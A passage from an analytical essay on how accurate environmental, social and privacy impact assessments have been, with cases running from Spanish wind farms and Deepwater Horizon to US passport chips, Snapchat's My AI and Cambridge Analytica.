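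Ferrer and colleagues reply that the approved farms killed an average of 1.33 birds per turbine per year, among the highest rates recorded. This shows that the authorities approved some dangerous sites, but the rejected sites could have been more dangerous.

They also argue that the approved and rejected sites overlapped enough in their vulture counts to be compared. They used the pattern at the approved farms to estimate that each turbine would kill between 0 and 3.4 vultures per year at the rejected site with the most vultures, and between 0 and 1.5 at the one with the fewest. These ranges overlap so much that vulture counts would be a poor basis for choosing between the two sites. But the estimate assumes that the pattern at the approved farms would also hold at the rejected sites, and nobody can test that without building there. The study is therefore good evidence that the assessments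 ranked the approved sites poorly, but much weaker evidence that the rejections were pointless.

The mine study has the same gap. Some companies may have abandoned mines because no plausible set of safeguards would have met the standards. Those assessments would count as successes, but the sample of 25 mines leaves them out.

### The Deepwater Horizon spill

Rare disasters are even harder to learn from, because there may be only one outcome to compare with the forecast. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well below. BOEM, the US offshore energy regulator, puts the release at about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, or 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day. The government's assessments for the area had put the most likely size of a large spill at 4,600 barrels, an amount the well released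 in about two hours.

The estimate of 4,600 barrels was for the "most likely" size of a large spill, and it may have been a fair guess. The more serious problem was that the assessors never analysed an extreme spill. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) describes the White House review of the assessments that covered the well. In the main one, from 2007, the agency considered spills of more than 1,000 and more than 10,000 barrels. It relied on the history of spills in US waters, so it did not regard a catastrophic spill as reasonably foreseeable. Yet it knew about Ixtoc I, a Mexican offshore well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months.

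An assessment that predicts the typical case correctly can still greatly underestimate the average harm if it leaves out the extreme case. Suppose that 99 of every 100 large spills release 4,600 barrels each and the other releases 4.9 million. The average is then about 54,000 barrels, and the largest spill accounts for more than 90% of the oil.

Other documents contained better numbers. In 2000 the agency had estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, and BP's own exploration plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day. Multiplying the two gives roughly 10 to 19 million barrels. That is two to four times too high, but much closer than the estimate of 4,600 barrels, which was about a thousand times too low.

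Nobody put those two numbers together in the environmental assessments, partly because of how the agency divided the work. It analysed oil spills when it planned lease sales across large areas of the Gulf, then relied on that analysis when it approved individual wells. For the Macondo well, it used exemptions from detailed review that dated from 1981 and 1986, before deepwater drilling was widespread. Other staff compared BP's worst case with the company's capacity to clean up a spill, but the environmental documents never included the figure. As with the Spanish wind farms, the assessors studied the risk on too broad a scale, although here the agency already had the missing detail.

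The Council's review recommended that future assessments analyse catastrophic spills even when they are unlikely. BOEM (2021) has since published such an analysis for the Gulf, which considers how long a spill might last separately for shallow and deep water.

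## Forecasts of social effects against later history

Impact statements also forecast how a project will affect the people who live near it, including how many newcomers will arrive, whether crime will rise and who will get the jobs. These effects depend partly on what people decide to do, which adds a source of error that forecasts of water pollution don't have. Workers may commute instead of moving to the nearest town, and a council that expects more crime may hire more police in advance.

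### How many workers would come

In the 1970s, US assessors usually forecast the social effects of a new power plant by estimating how many people would move to the area. They started with the engineering firm's figure for the peak number of construction workers, added the jobs the project would create in local shops and services, and subtracted the jobs local people would fill. They assumed newcomers would take the rest. From the number of newcomers, they worked out how many houses, classrooms and police cars the nearby towns would need.

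Researchers at the Denver Research Institute went back to 12 communities, from Maine to California, that had hosted power plants. In their results, published in 1981, the forecast of the peak construction workforce was too low for 14 of 15 projects, though for two of the 14 it was within 5%. On average, the actual peak was 60–70% above the forecast. At the Jim Bridger coal plant in Wyoming, the forecast for the first two units was 1,200 workers, but the actual peak was 3,200. The forecast for a later unit was 1,700, perhaps because the forecasters had adjusted for the earlier error, but the peak was only 954. The 15 projects were not a representative sample, so the average may not hold for other plants.

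Assessors also made mistakes in the later steps. They often assumed that each construction job would create two or more other local jobs, when a realistic figure was between 0.1 and 0.5. They overestimated how many of the construction jobs local people would fill, forgetting that a bricklayer can't replace an electrician and that employers on unionised sites won't hire non-union workers. They also expected newcomers to settle in the nearest towns, but many preferred to commute long distances from larger ones, or stayed in temporary quarters during the week and went home at weekends.

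Some of these errors cancel. Suppose assessors expect a plant to employ 1,000 construction workers, each of whom supports two further jobs, and expect local people to fill half of the 3,000 jobs. They forecast that newcomers will fill the other 1,500. The plant then employs 1,650 construction workers, each of whom supports only 0.3 further jobs, and local people fill 30% of the total. Newcomers still fill about 1,500 jobs, although all three assumptions were badly wrong. An auditor who checked only the number of newcomers would judge the forecast accurate, but the same method could fail in the next town, where the errors might add up instead.

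Forecasts of total population look better. *An assessment of the accuracy of a regional economic-demographic projection model* (Murdock, Leistritz and colleagues, 1984) tested a type of computer model that assessors often used for impact statements. The researchers ran the model on 1970 data and compared its projections for 1980 with that year's census. The average error, ignoring direction, was 10% for 106 counties and 14% for 553 towns and other places. The errors were much smaller excluding places with fewer than 1,000 people, where a few families can noticeably change the total.

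The model did about as well as other projection methods, so its accuracy was respectable but did not justify its extra complexity. The test is also little guide to the accuracy of forecasts for particular projects, because most of a county's residents would live there with or without a new mine. A model could forecast the population of a county of 10,000 people to within 10% and still fail to predict whether a mine would bring 300 newcomers or 1,200.

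A model that works in one place may also rest on assumptions that are wrong in another. In a paper in the *Proceedings of the Alaska Symposium on the Social, Economic, and Cultural Impacts*, edited by Yarie (1983), the same team describes adapting a North Dakota model for Texas. The original model treated people who lived outside towns as farm workers, which was roughly true in North Dakota. In East Texas, many people who lived outside towns commuted to cities. In the team's worked example, the method gives a county of 15,000 people only 720 jobs.

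The Texas model also predicted surprisingly healthy local budgets because of a subtle error in a routine for printing reports. The team could think of several reasons why Texas might be different, including its taxes on power plants. They admit that it is tempting to blame real differences between places when an error is hard to find.

### Crime and disruption in boomtowns

The number of newcomers mattered because researchers expected rapid growth to damage small towns. Two studies from 1974 and 1975 described disproportionate increases in crime, divorce, and child and spousal abuse in boomtowns, mostly in the American West. They also suggested that large projects would permanently change how rural people made a living and dealt with one another.

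Murdock, Leistritz and Hamm (1985), in *The State of Socioeconomic Impact Analysis*, review the dispute that followed. In 1982 Kenneth Wilkinson and colleagues argued that incidents had increased in boomtowns, but that rates had not once researchers used appropriate population figures. If a town grows from 5,000 to 10,000 people and burglaries rise from 50 to 100 a year, the police have twice as much work, but each resident's risk is the same. William Freudenburg, Stan Albrecht and others disputed Wilkinson's conclusion, but later studies, including one that Albrecht co-wrote, tended to support it. Murdock and colleagues conclude that disruption was often lower than the boomtown literature had anticipated, though they accept that substantial disagreement remained. Some of the supporting evidence was their own, so they were also parties to the dispute.

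A crime rate can also mislead. Construction crews are mostly young men, who commit more crime than average almost everywhere, so their arrival could raise a town's crime rate even if nobody's behaviour changed. A police chief would still need more officers, but a sociologist testing whether rapid growth breaks down social ties would have to compare people of the same age and sex before and after the boom. They could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the forecast came true.

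Findings also depend on when researchers visit. During construction, the mix of occupations in nine western communities differed from that in places without a project, but the differences had generally disappeared afterwards. Support for the projects fell during construction and recovered once the plant or mine was running. This evidence suggests that the early researchers were partly right about the construction years but wrong to expect permanent change.

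The dispute over psychological stress was even less settled. Some researchers found high levels, at least among particular groups, and others found none. Murdock and colleagues therefore don't reject the boomtown forecast outright. They think the effects could be quite negative, but that the worst fell on particular groups and areas.

### Promised jobs and taxes

Officials weigh forecasts of benefits as well as harms when they approve a project, but auditors have checked the benefit forecasts much less often. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) checked them for three coal mines in British Columbia that lie in the critical habitat of endangered caribou. The mines delivered 59% of the jobs and 34% of the corporate tax revenue that their assessments had forecast.

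Errors of this size can undo the case for a project even if the assessors predicted the harm perfectly. If officials value the mine's benefits at 100 and its harm to caribou at 50 on the same scale, the mine looks clearly worthwhile. If the benefits turn out to be 59, it is barely worthwhile, and if they turn out to be 34, it does more harm than good.

The forecasts of construction workers at the power plants were too low, and the forecasts of jobs at the coal mines were too high. Both errors made the projects look better, because extra construction workers put more pressure on housing and schools near a power plant, while officials in British Columbia weighed the mine jobs as the benefit against the damage. Developers shading their forecasts in their own favour would produce this pattern, but it could also have innocent causes, since large construction projects often overrun and a mine's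 hiring and profits depend on the price of coal. Eighteen projects from two unrelated samples can't settle which explanation is right.

*The commercial determinants of social impact assessment in the global mining industry* (Bainton and Kung, 2026) gives some support to the less innocent explanation. It draws on interviews with about 45 experienced practitioners, most of them consultants or mining company staff. The company usually writes the brief, hires the consultant and uses the report to get its permit. One executive saw no point in an assessment that didn't win regulatory approval. Others described companies copying briefs from earlier projects and setting budgets before anybody knew what the study needed to find out.

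Even a good forecast may not reach the people who could use it. A manager told Bainton and Kung that the approvals team commissioned the assessment, then moved on and took its files before the mine's staff took over. Practitioners thought that companies made better use of assessments they had commissioned to understand a particular problem. The interviews can explain why forecasts might be poor or biased, but they don't show how accurate the forecasts were.

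Measuring that requires data collected while the project is under way, and the British auditors found that often nobody had collected any. *The evolving approach to the assessment of the local socio-economic impacts* (Glasson, 2024) describes a study that did collect such data. Glasson and colleagues followed the construction of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk from 1988 to 1995. They tracked local hiring, housing and crime, and surveyed residents, schools, businesses and, every two years, about a fifth of the workforce. Nuclear Electric, the developer, paid for the work.

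Glasson later led a shorter study of the early construction of Hinkley Point C in Somerset. A nuclear station can employ around 10,500 construction workers in the peak years and take 10 to 12 years to build, which leaves time to correct a bad forecast. If more workers than expected are renting homes in one town, the developer can open a hostel or run buses from elsewhere. Glasson argues for monitoring because it shows managers where actual effects differ from predicted ones, so they can adjust the project while it is under way. Managers at the Western Australian dam made the same kind of adjustment for lampreys.

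### What people expected of the telephone

The social effects of a whole technology are harder to trace than those of a power station, because there is no single site to monitor. John Schaeffer, who ran a corporation owned by Inupiat people in north-west Alaska, gave an example in Yarie's volume. New housing in the villages had put grandparents at one end of town and scattered their children across the rest. Families got telephones to keep in touch and stopped gathering in person, and Schaeffer thought the change had broken down the social structure of the village. A researcher might blame telephones for this harm, or credit them with helping families whom the housing had separated.

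Ithiel de Sola Pool, who directed a research programme on communications policy at MIT, studied forecasts of the telephone's social effects in his book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He examined predictions made between 1876 and the Second World War by journalists, historians, sociologists and the people who built the telephone system, and asked which had been good and why.

According to Elon University's summary of the forecasts, people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, let families move out of cities, reduce loneliness, take business from the post office and spoil the art of writing. Some thought it would help criminals, and others thought it would help the police. Both groups were right in the sense that criminals and police officers use telephones, but to judge the telephone's overall effect on crime, Pool would have needed to know how much crime there would have been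 without it.

The fear that the telephone would harm privacy raises the same difficulty. Operators and neighbours on shared lines did listen in, but telephone calls also replaced many unannounced visits and let people discuss private matters without putting them in writing. Counting the forecast as correct therefore doesn't show whether people ended up with more privacy or less. Pool wrote that "post-diction is almost as hard as prediction" in a passage that appears in American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*.

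According to Pool, the prediction that telephones would defeat crime, which looks naive today, came from journalists and reformers rather than from the telephone's developers or experts on policing. Pool was more troubled that historians and social scientists had produced so few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects. Part of the poor record therefore reflects a lack of serious attempts, and is weak evidence of how well a serious attempt would have done.

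*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared a broader sample of predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. John Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, made both kinds of prediction. In 1891 he correctly thought that wireless telephony was possible. He also thought that a world telephone system would give humanity a common language or understanding and join it in one brotherhood, but no such brotherhood followed when the system was built.

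Technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy in Wise's sample, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. If the same holds for AI, engineers' forecasts of how their laboratory's models will affect jobs may deserve no special weight. But the comparison is loose, because the 1890–1940 forecasters mostly lacked the data and methods that a modern assessor has.

Wise's evidence is stronger than the familiar stories about experts' bad predictions. American Heritage tells many of these stories, including how Western Union turned down Alexander Graham Bell's patents for $100,000 and how Edison thought the phonograph had no commercial value. People remember these forecasts because they failed, and some may not be genuine. Elon University reproduces a scathing report on the telephone from a Western Union committee, but warns that some believe it is apocryphal.

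### The right effect from the wrong device

Forecasters sometimes foresaw what people would want from a technology but not which device would provide it. Many of the telephone's early admirers saw it as a way to broadcast. In Hungary in 1893, Theodore Puskas started a telephone newspaper that sent subscribers news, stock prices, concerts and lectures, and it eventually had more than 6,000 of them. People did come to listen to news and music at home, but on the radio, which did the job better.

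In 1982, the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California, assessed teletext and videotex, two systems for sending text and services to televisions or special terminals. The researchers expected one or the other to be fairly widespread by 1998. Neither caught on in the US, but about a quarter of Americans were online by that year, and they used the internet for much of what the researchers had described.

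Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* compares the assessment with life in 2014. It lists seven forecasts that would sound familiar, including more work from home, news tailored to each reader and on-demand music. One of the seven was a clear warning about privacy, that the systems would carry information about people's habits out of their homes. Three other forecasts had not come true or were not yet common: regular electronic referendums, the possible end of the two-party system, and computers that would reorder groceries.

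The seven out of ten on Pew's list can't be compared directly with Wise's much lower result. Pew's list comes from a short article about how much the researchers got right, and the writer chose which forecasts to include from a whole book. Most of the seven also give the direction of a change without its size. Still, the privacy warning described a specific mechanism that did not depend on videotex. Any two-way service that delivers shopping and news to a household can record what the household buys and reads. An assessor who reasons from what a product must do to work may therefore foresee a harm even when the product fails.

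Other assessments contain much less that can be checked. *Critical Connections*, the Office of Technology Assessment's report on communication technologies for a House committee, says in its introduction that these technologies will "undoubtedly generate a number of significant social problems", a prediction too vague for any plausible history to prove wrong. It adds that the effects will depend on decisions people were then making. An introduction is not the place for detailed forecasts, and the office's job was to give Congress options. But such advice consists largely of forecasts of what will happen if Congress takes a particular action. A scorer can test only those whose condition was met, so the warnings that Congress heeded are the hardest to check.

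### Which warnings were false alarms

Some warnings about social effects seem to have been false alarms. Early boomtown researchers thought poor people, the young, women and especially the elderly would suffer most. According to Murdock and colleagues, later studies found that the elderly had generally not been harmed and that women had not suffered disproportionately. Later evidence supported the prediction of serious harm mainly for the young, who had to cope with both adolescence and a fast-changing town and lacked the social support that adults had built up.

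Neither an average score for the four forecasts nor a verdict on the boomtown forecast as a whole would show which warnings were accurate. A town that acted on all four would have spent much of its money on the wrong people, and one that ignored them all because boomtown fears were exaggerated would have neglected its teenagers.

Some towns may also have prevented the disruption that researchers expected. Officials in towns that grew in the late 1970s could read about the troubles of towns that had grown earlier, and build housing or hire social workers in time.

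The oil boom in Shetland, off the north of Scotland, left better evidence of how people responded to a warning. Geoffrey Larminie, who described the oil industry's experience there in Yarie's volume, recalled that the islanders knew of at least 34 companies that had oil, or hoped to find it, in the waters to the east, and feared that each would want its own terminal. The council obtained special powers from Parliament, chose one site for a shared terminal and one overland pipeline route, and made the companies use them. By Larminie's account, this stopped both the spread of installations and speculation in land. He spoke from the industry's side and called the arrangement highly successful, which islanders might have disputed. But the council's intervention is a good reason not to count the islanders' fear of many terminals as a false alarm.

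## Privacy impact assessments

Researchers have checked old forecasts of dust, stream pollution and construction workforces against what happened, but nobody appears to have done the same for forecasts of privacy harms. *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) screened 746 records from four databases and reviewed the 45 studies that dealt with privacy impact assessments (PIAs) in real use. It describes no study that compared predicted harms with the harms that followed. PIAs therefore have no known hit rate or false alarm rate, and claims that they predict privacy harms well or badly rest on impressions and individual cases.

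### What researchers have measured instead

Most of the 45 studies are about how organisations carry out PIAs and what practitioners think of them. Thirty contain original research, mainly case studies and interviews, and only four use surveys. Iwaya and colleagues graded the original research and found that most of the qualitative studies did not properly explain how the researchers gathered or analysed their data.

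Studies disagree about whether PIAs work. Some practitioners say the benefits far outweigh the costs, while others point out that there is little evidence that PIAs achieve their aims. One survey reached a representative group, 17 of the 27 data protection authorities then in the EU, but it mostly asked for their opinions. More opinions won't settle the disagreement, because regulators can't tell whether even a careful assessment listed the right harms until the system has been running for a while.

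In *On the Evaluation of Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had rarely evaluated how assessment methods perform in practice, and that most evaluations were case studies. A case study can show that a hospital's staff managed to complete an assessment, but somebody has to check what went wrong after launch to establish whether they foresaw the right harms.

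*Privacy impact assessment reports* (Wadhwa, 2012) examined the strengths, weaknesses and impacts of published reports from five countries. Wadhwa believed that no earlier paper had reviewed actual reports, and called for a central repository of PIAs. Without one, researchers can read only the reports that organisations choose to publish, which are probably their better ones.

Few organisations publish the results of their privacy impact assessments. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), the EU and UK version, and received 29 usable answers in March 2025. Only 7% of respondents said their organisation made its results public, though another 41% said theirs shared them with outsiders on request.

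Some 58% of respondents rated their own DPIAs good or very good, and only one rated them poor. But it is unclear what they based these ratings on. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) reports interviews with 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. Twelve of them had no explicit criterion for a good assessment, and nine others mentioned completeness, such as whether the document answered all the questions. An American privacy engineer said it was very hard to know how accurate the answers were without testing them.

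A security breach is an obvious occasion to test a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because it reveals a harm that the assessors either predicted or missed. Yet only 24% of the respondents to Hansen and colleagues' survey said that a breach would lead them to review a DPIA. So few people answered that the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%, even if the sample had been random. It was not random, because the researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, and people found that way are probably more interested in privacy than most. Some may also have left the option blank because they had never had a breach.

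Privacy harms would be harder to count than noise or dust, even for a well-funded auditor. A person whose job application fails because of a leaked medical record may never learn the reason. An auditor would therefore hear about large breaches but miss many smaller harms. As a result, the auditor might count some correct warnings as false alarms.

### The same technology at two agencies

Without audits, individual cases can show how assessments go wrong, but not how often. Since 2002, US law has required federal agencies to do a privacy impact assessment before they build or buy a computer system that holds identifiable personal information. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) compared two agencies that faced this requirement while considering the same technology, a radio chip that machines can read without contact.

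The State Department wanted to put radio chips in passports. Each chip would hold the details on the passport's data page and a digital copy of the photograph. The department's published privacy impact assessment, from 2004, had seven paragraphs. It didn't mention the radio technology, name any privacy risks the chips might create, or discuss any alternatives.

The main risk was skimming, in which a stranger with a reader copies the data from a chip without the owner's knowledge. Someone could also use the chips to pick out Americans in a crowd. Officials had been discussing skimming since at least January 2003, according to internal documents that the department later had to release. They didn't order tests until February 2005, several months after the PIA was complete. That same month, the department proposed a rule that dismissed encryption as unnecessary because the chip held only what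 was printed on the passport page, even though skimming would let a stranger read that data while the passport was closed in someone's pocket.

After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that let only authorised readers access the data, and encryption. These changes contributed to a year's delay. The PIA clearly left out a serious risk, but the critics' warning can't be tested because nobody knows how many passports thieves would have skimmed without the changes that people outside the process prompted.

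The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed putting the chips in forms carried by foreign visitors, as part of US-VISIT, a system that tracked those visitors as they entered and left the country. Each chip would hold only a number, which officials could use to find the visitor's record in a database. The department's PIAs described how data would move through the system, paired each threat with a safeguard, and explained why DHS chose the design.

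The US-VISIT assessments also offer some evidence that a PIA can change a system before launch. DHS's chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, who complained that visitors had too little information about how to correct a wrong record and that the rules on keeping data were unclear. Bamberger and Mulligan report that later PIAs and the eventual design reflected issues raised in these meetings and in experts' comments. But DHS published the first PIA on 4 January 2004, as it began deploying the system, so critics could use it only to influence later phases.

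In 2007, after tests at five border crossings, the department abandoned the radio chips. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process helped greatly by exposing the plan to scrutiny. But the department said it dropped the chips because they didn't work as intended, and congressional auditors had pointed out that the chips couldn't prove that the person leaving was the person who had entered. The plan might well have failed even without a privacy assessment.

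Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference between the two agencies mainly to staff and independence. Congress had required DHS to have a privacy officer. The first, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, had held similar posts at a technology company and another department, and reported directly to the secretary. She kept the department and the White House from editing her office's PIAs, placed privacy specialists in the units that ran the programmes, and helped create an outside advisory committee. At the State Department, privacy was one of many duties of the assistant secretary for administration, and that post was empty for more than a year after May 2005.

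This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases, and one of its sources is an interview with Kelly. The agencies also differed in other ways. DHS was new, so its privacy office could develop alongside the rest of the department instead of having to change old habits. A strong privacy office also didn't guarantee good work throughout the department. According to government figures for 2006, DHS lacked a complete and current PIA for 76% of the systems that needed one.

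The State Department, by contrast, reported PIAs for 151% of its covered systems, an impossible figure caused by a difference in terminology. A ranking based only on document counts would have placed it far above DHS.

In March 2008, the public learned of a privacy harm at the State Department, where contractors' employees had looked at the passport files of Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and John McCain. Nextgov's *No Hearings on Privacy Assessments?* (2008) links the snooping to agencies' lax attitude to PIAs, citing Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group. In Senate testimony that July, CDT (2008) said most of the department's PIAs were one or two pages long. CDT had complained to the secretary of state about the passport PIAs a year earlier and received no reply.

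The group was right that the department was careless about privacy, but it had complained about electronic passports and a border card, and the snooping happened in the department's own files. A longer PIA might have named snooping as a risk without stopping it. Showing that thin assessments lead to more snooping would require comparing agencies that wrote thin ones with agencies that wrote thorough ones.

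### Warnings that nobody followed up

State Department officials knew about skimming but left it out of the assessment. The cars that photographed streets for Google's Street View also recorded the locations of Wi-Fi networks, to help phones work out where they were. Between 2007 and 2010, the cars collected content that people sent over unencrypted networks, including emails and passwords. A Google engineer had written down a privacy concern, but his colleagues did nothing about it.

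The US Federal Communications Commission's findings of April 2012 describe a 2006 design document by the engineer who wrote the software. In it, he noted that people might be concerned about Google logging their internet traffic together with their location, but he played the concern down because a car would not stay near anyone for long. He also listed a discussion of privacy with a company lawyer as a task, but the discussion never took place. Project managers told the Commission that they had not read the document.

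In a note that was not a formal PIA, the engineer correctly predicted the harm but underestimated its size. Although a car collects little data from a house it passes in a few seconds, a fleet that passes millions of houses will capture some passwords as people send them. A reviewer could have noticed the error without special knowledge of privacy law.

The case shows that a company can overlook an accurate warning, but it doesn't show how often such warnings are accurate, since the note became public only because of the scandal.

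A Belgian consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that completed data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) were set aside and forgotten. Eleven of the 26 interviewees discussed checking whether organisations had installed the promised safeguards. Six described following up, but others could see little or none of the work, or took no part in it. At one Brazilian organisation, a project could go ahead while staff were still putting the safeguards in place, if the organisation accepted the remaining risk and documented the work.

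The privacy interviews give no figure to set beside the Western Australian audit, where developers carried out 92% of the measures they had planned.

### Late and missing assessments

England's Covid-19 Test and Trace programme began on 28 May 2020. Its staff asked infected people for their personal details and the names of people they had been near. The Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, threatened legal action, and in July the government conceded that it had launched the programme without the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the law required. The health department said it had no evidence of anyone using the data unlawfully.

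Both sides could have been right. The law requires an assessment because a system might cause harm, so the government could break the law without harming anyone. A study of how accurate DPIAs are would leave the programme out, because without an assessment there is no prediction to compare with what happened.

Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, had less reason to hurry than the government, which could cite an emergency. Snap released My AI, a chatbot inside the app, to paying subscribers in February 2023 and to other users in April. In October, the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, issued a preliminary notice after provisionally finding that Snap's assessment before launch had not adequately covered the privacy risks to users, particularly those aged 13 to 17.

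The regulator closed the case in May 2024 because Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly and shown that it had put suitable safeguards in place. The investigation led to a better assessment, but about a year after the chatbot had reached all users. The regulator was judging whether the assessment met the legal standard, so its decision doesn't show whether Snap predicted the right harms. Snap could also draw on months of use when it wrote the revised assessment, so that version can't count as a forecast made before release.

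Late assessments seem to be common. Several of the interviewed professionals said that organisations mostly treat PIAs as an afterthought, carrying them out when changes are harder to make. Iwaya and colleagues found the same complaint in earlier studies, which describe assessments that began after the design was fixed and most of the money was spent. In another case that Bamberger and Mulligan cite, DHS developed a data-mining tool without assessing its privacy risks, and congressional auditors warned that adding controls later could be expensive.

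An assessment may be more accurate the later it is written, because the assessors can examine a finished system instead of a plan. This is a small instance of the Collingridge dilemma. An organisation could make its PIAs look accurate by writing them after launch, when they would do the least good. Anyone who scores PIAs should therefore record when the assessors wrote each warning and whether the organisation could still have acted on it.

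### Why compliance crowds out prediction

Many assessments, even early ones, contain few forecasts to score. Clarke insists that a PIA is more than a check of legal compliance, but the people who write PIAs often use them mainly for that. When Wairimu and colleagues asked interviewees about benefits to the organisation, the largest group named compliance and governance. Several saw a PIA as a way to manage risks to the organisation, though they thought a DPIA should look at risks to the people whose data the organisation holds.

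A company assessing a product, such as an app that records where its users go, can more easily judge whether it complies with privacy rules than whether it will cause harm, because the evidence about compliance already exists.

| Compliance question | Testable prediction |
|---|---|
| Has the company named a legal basis for collecting location data? | Within a year, at least one employee will look up a person's location without a work reason. |
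| Does the privacy notice mention advertisers? | Fewer than half of users will know that advertisers receive their location. |
| Has the company set a date for deleting old records? | A month after that date, copies of at least 5% of the records will remain. |

A lawyer can answer the questions on the left in an afternoon, and a regulator can confirm the answers from the company's files. For the predictions on the right, someone has to estimate how people will behave and later check whether the estimate was correct. Wrong predictions may embarrass the company, and it can usually leave predictions out without anyone noticing.

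An organisation can also comply with privacy law and still do harm. According to Clarke, most of the principles governments adopted from the 1970s onwards let each organisation define the purposes of its own systems. An assessor then checks whether the organisation uses the data for those purposes, and a broad enough purpose will cover almost any use. A US commission complained in 1977 that the Privacy Act provided no way to ask whether a record-keeping system should exist at all.

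In Hansen and colleagues' survey, 90% of respondents used a text template for their data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), and 86% used a checklist when deciding whether a full DPIA was necessary. An American consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that a broad question, such as whether a project uses personal data, lets staff answer "no" and skip the assessment. The consultant recommended asking about specific types of data, such as names and biometric records. But even a checklist with specific questions can only remind assessors of harms that its author had already thought of.

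The people most likely to think of other harms are often left out of the assessment. Only 17% of the survey's respondents said their DPIA teams included a representative of the people whose data the organisation would use. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed involving such people, 11 said it rarely or never happened. Some gave practical reasons, including confidentiality and the cost of consulting millions of customers.

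Many assessors try to estimate risk, but often in a form that nobody can check. *Technocracy, pseudoscience and performative compliance* (2023) distinguishes a privacy risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how serious each harm is, from a looser PIA, which may only list harms. A list can at least be compared with later events to see which harms it missed. Two of the paper's interviewees described a method that multiplies a likelihood from one to five by an impact from one to five. Under this method, a rare but disastrous harm and a near-certain but minor one can both score five. If an assessor gives a leak a likelihood of three and no leak occurs, nobody can tell whether the rating was wrong unless the assessor has explained what a three means.

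The rule on consulting regulators may also discourage honest forecasts. The duty applies only if a high risk remains after safeguards, so an assessor who rates the remaining risk as medium avoids the delay. Mining companies faced a similar incentive, and nearly all their assessments predicted clean water once safeguards were in place. Only three of the 26 privacy professionals mentioned consulting a regulator. This could be because assessors understate the remaining risk, or because safeguards really do reduce most risks.

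Assessors who depend on the organisation for their income also have a reason to be cautious. Iwaya and colleagues cite practitioners who found it hard to be independent of the people paying them, and one account of clients who wanted a report worded to hide the main problems from potential critics. Publishing every PIA would let researchers score the predictions, but it might also make assessors more guarded. As a compromise, organisations could give the full predictions to a regulator or an independent researcher in confidence, and the results could be published later.

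Compliance work can prevent harm without predicting it. If a rule against collecting unnecessary data leads a company to delete its users' home addresses, a thief who breaks in can't steal them, whether or not anyone foresaw the theft. A PIA made up only of legal checks may protect people well against familiar harms. It is less likely to help with a new kind of product, where the rules don't yet cover what might go wrong.

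The law sometimes requires more than a check of legal compliance. In its 2003 guidance, the White House budget office told US agencies to identify privacy threats, discuss alternatives and safeguards, and state which choices they had made because of the PIA. The State Department's seven-paragraph PIA left out most of this. Bamberger and Mulligan found that oversight was weak and that nobody had yet challenged a PIA in court. They contrast this with environmental impact statements, which agencies also resisted until judges and a White House council began to enforce the requirement.

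In January 2024 the budget office asked the public how PIAs could do more to reduce privacy risks, including those that AI makes worse. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) urged the office to update the guidance and to make agencies comply with existing requirements.

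## Warnings inside and outside social media companies

Organisations rarely publish their privacy assessments, but leaks and lawsuits have exposed much of what staff at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wrote about its products. Outsiders also warned the company, sometimes years before a harm became public. Four cases are documented in enough detail to compare the warnings with what happened: outside developers' access to Facebook data, hate speech in Myanmar, a 2018 change to the way Facebook ranks posts, and Instagram's effects on teenagers.

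Journalists and lawyers looked for these documents because something seemed to have gone wrong, so the cases are selected on the outcome. Many of the best-known documents also aren't forecasts, because they report research on products that millions of people already used.

### Outside developers and Facebook's data

From 2007, outside developers could build games and quizzes that ran on Facebook. Anyone who installed one could give its developer access to their friends' data as well as their own. In July 2009, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Facebook lacked adequate safeguards to stop developers from reading more data than they needed. A month later, the Northern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union released a Facebook quiz that showed people how much a quiz developer could learn about them and their friends.

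Sandy Parakilas handled privacy problems with outside apps at Facebook in 2011 and 2012. By his account, he gave senior executives a map of the platform's weaknesses in mid-2012, with a list of who might exploit them, including foreign governments and data brokers. He was mainly concerned that Facebook couldn't see what developers did with data after it left the company's servers. He says one executive discouraged him from investigating by asking whether he really wanted to see what he would find. Parakilas told this story publicly only years after he left, so his account is weaker evidence than the original document would be.

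In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, collected data through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) reports that the data covered about 87 million profiles, or roughly 320 per installation. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that produced targeted political advertisements for the 2016 US election. The public learned the full scale in 2018.

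Facebook had announced in April 2014 that it would fix this by ending apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's quiz, a year to adjust. Parakilas had correctly identified the weakness, though he hadn't estimated how many people it would affect. It is much less clear that the data changed any votes. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used familiar methods and widely available tools.

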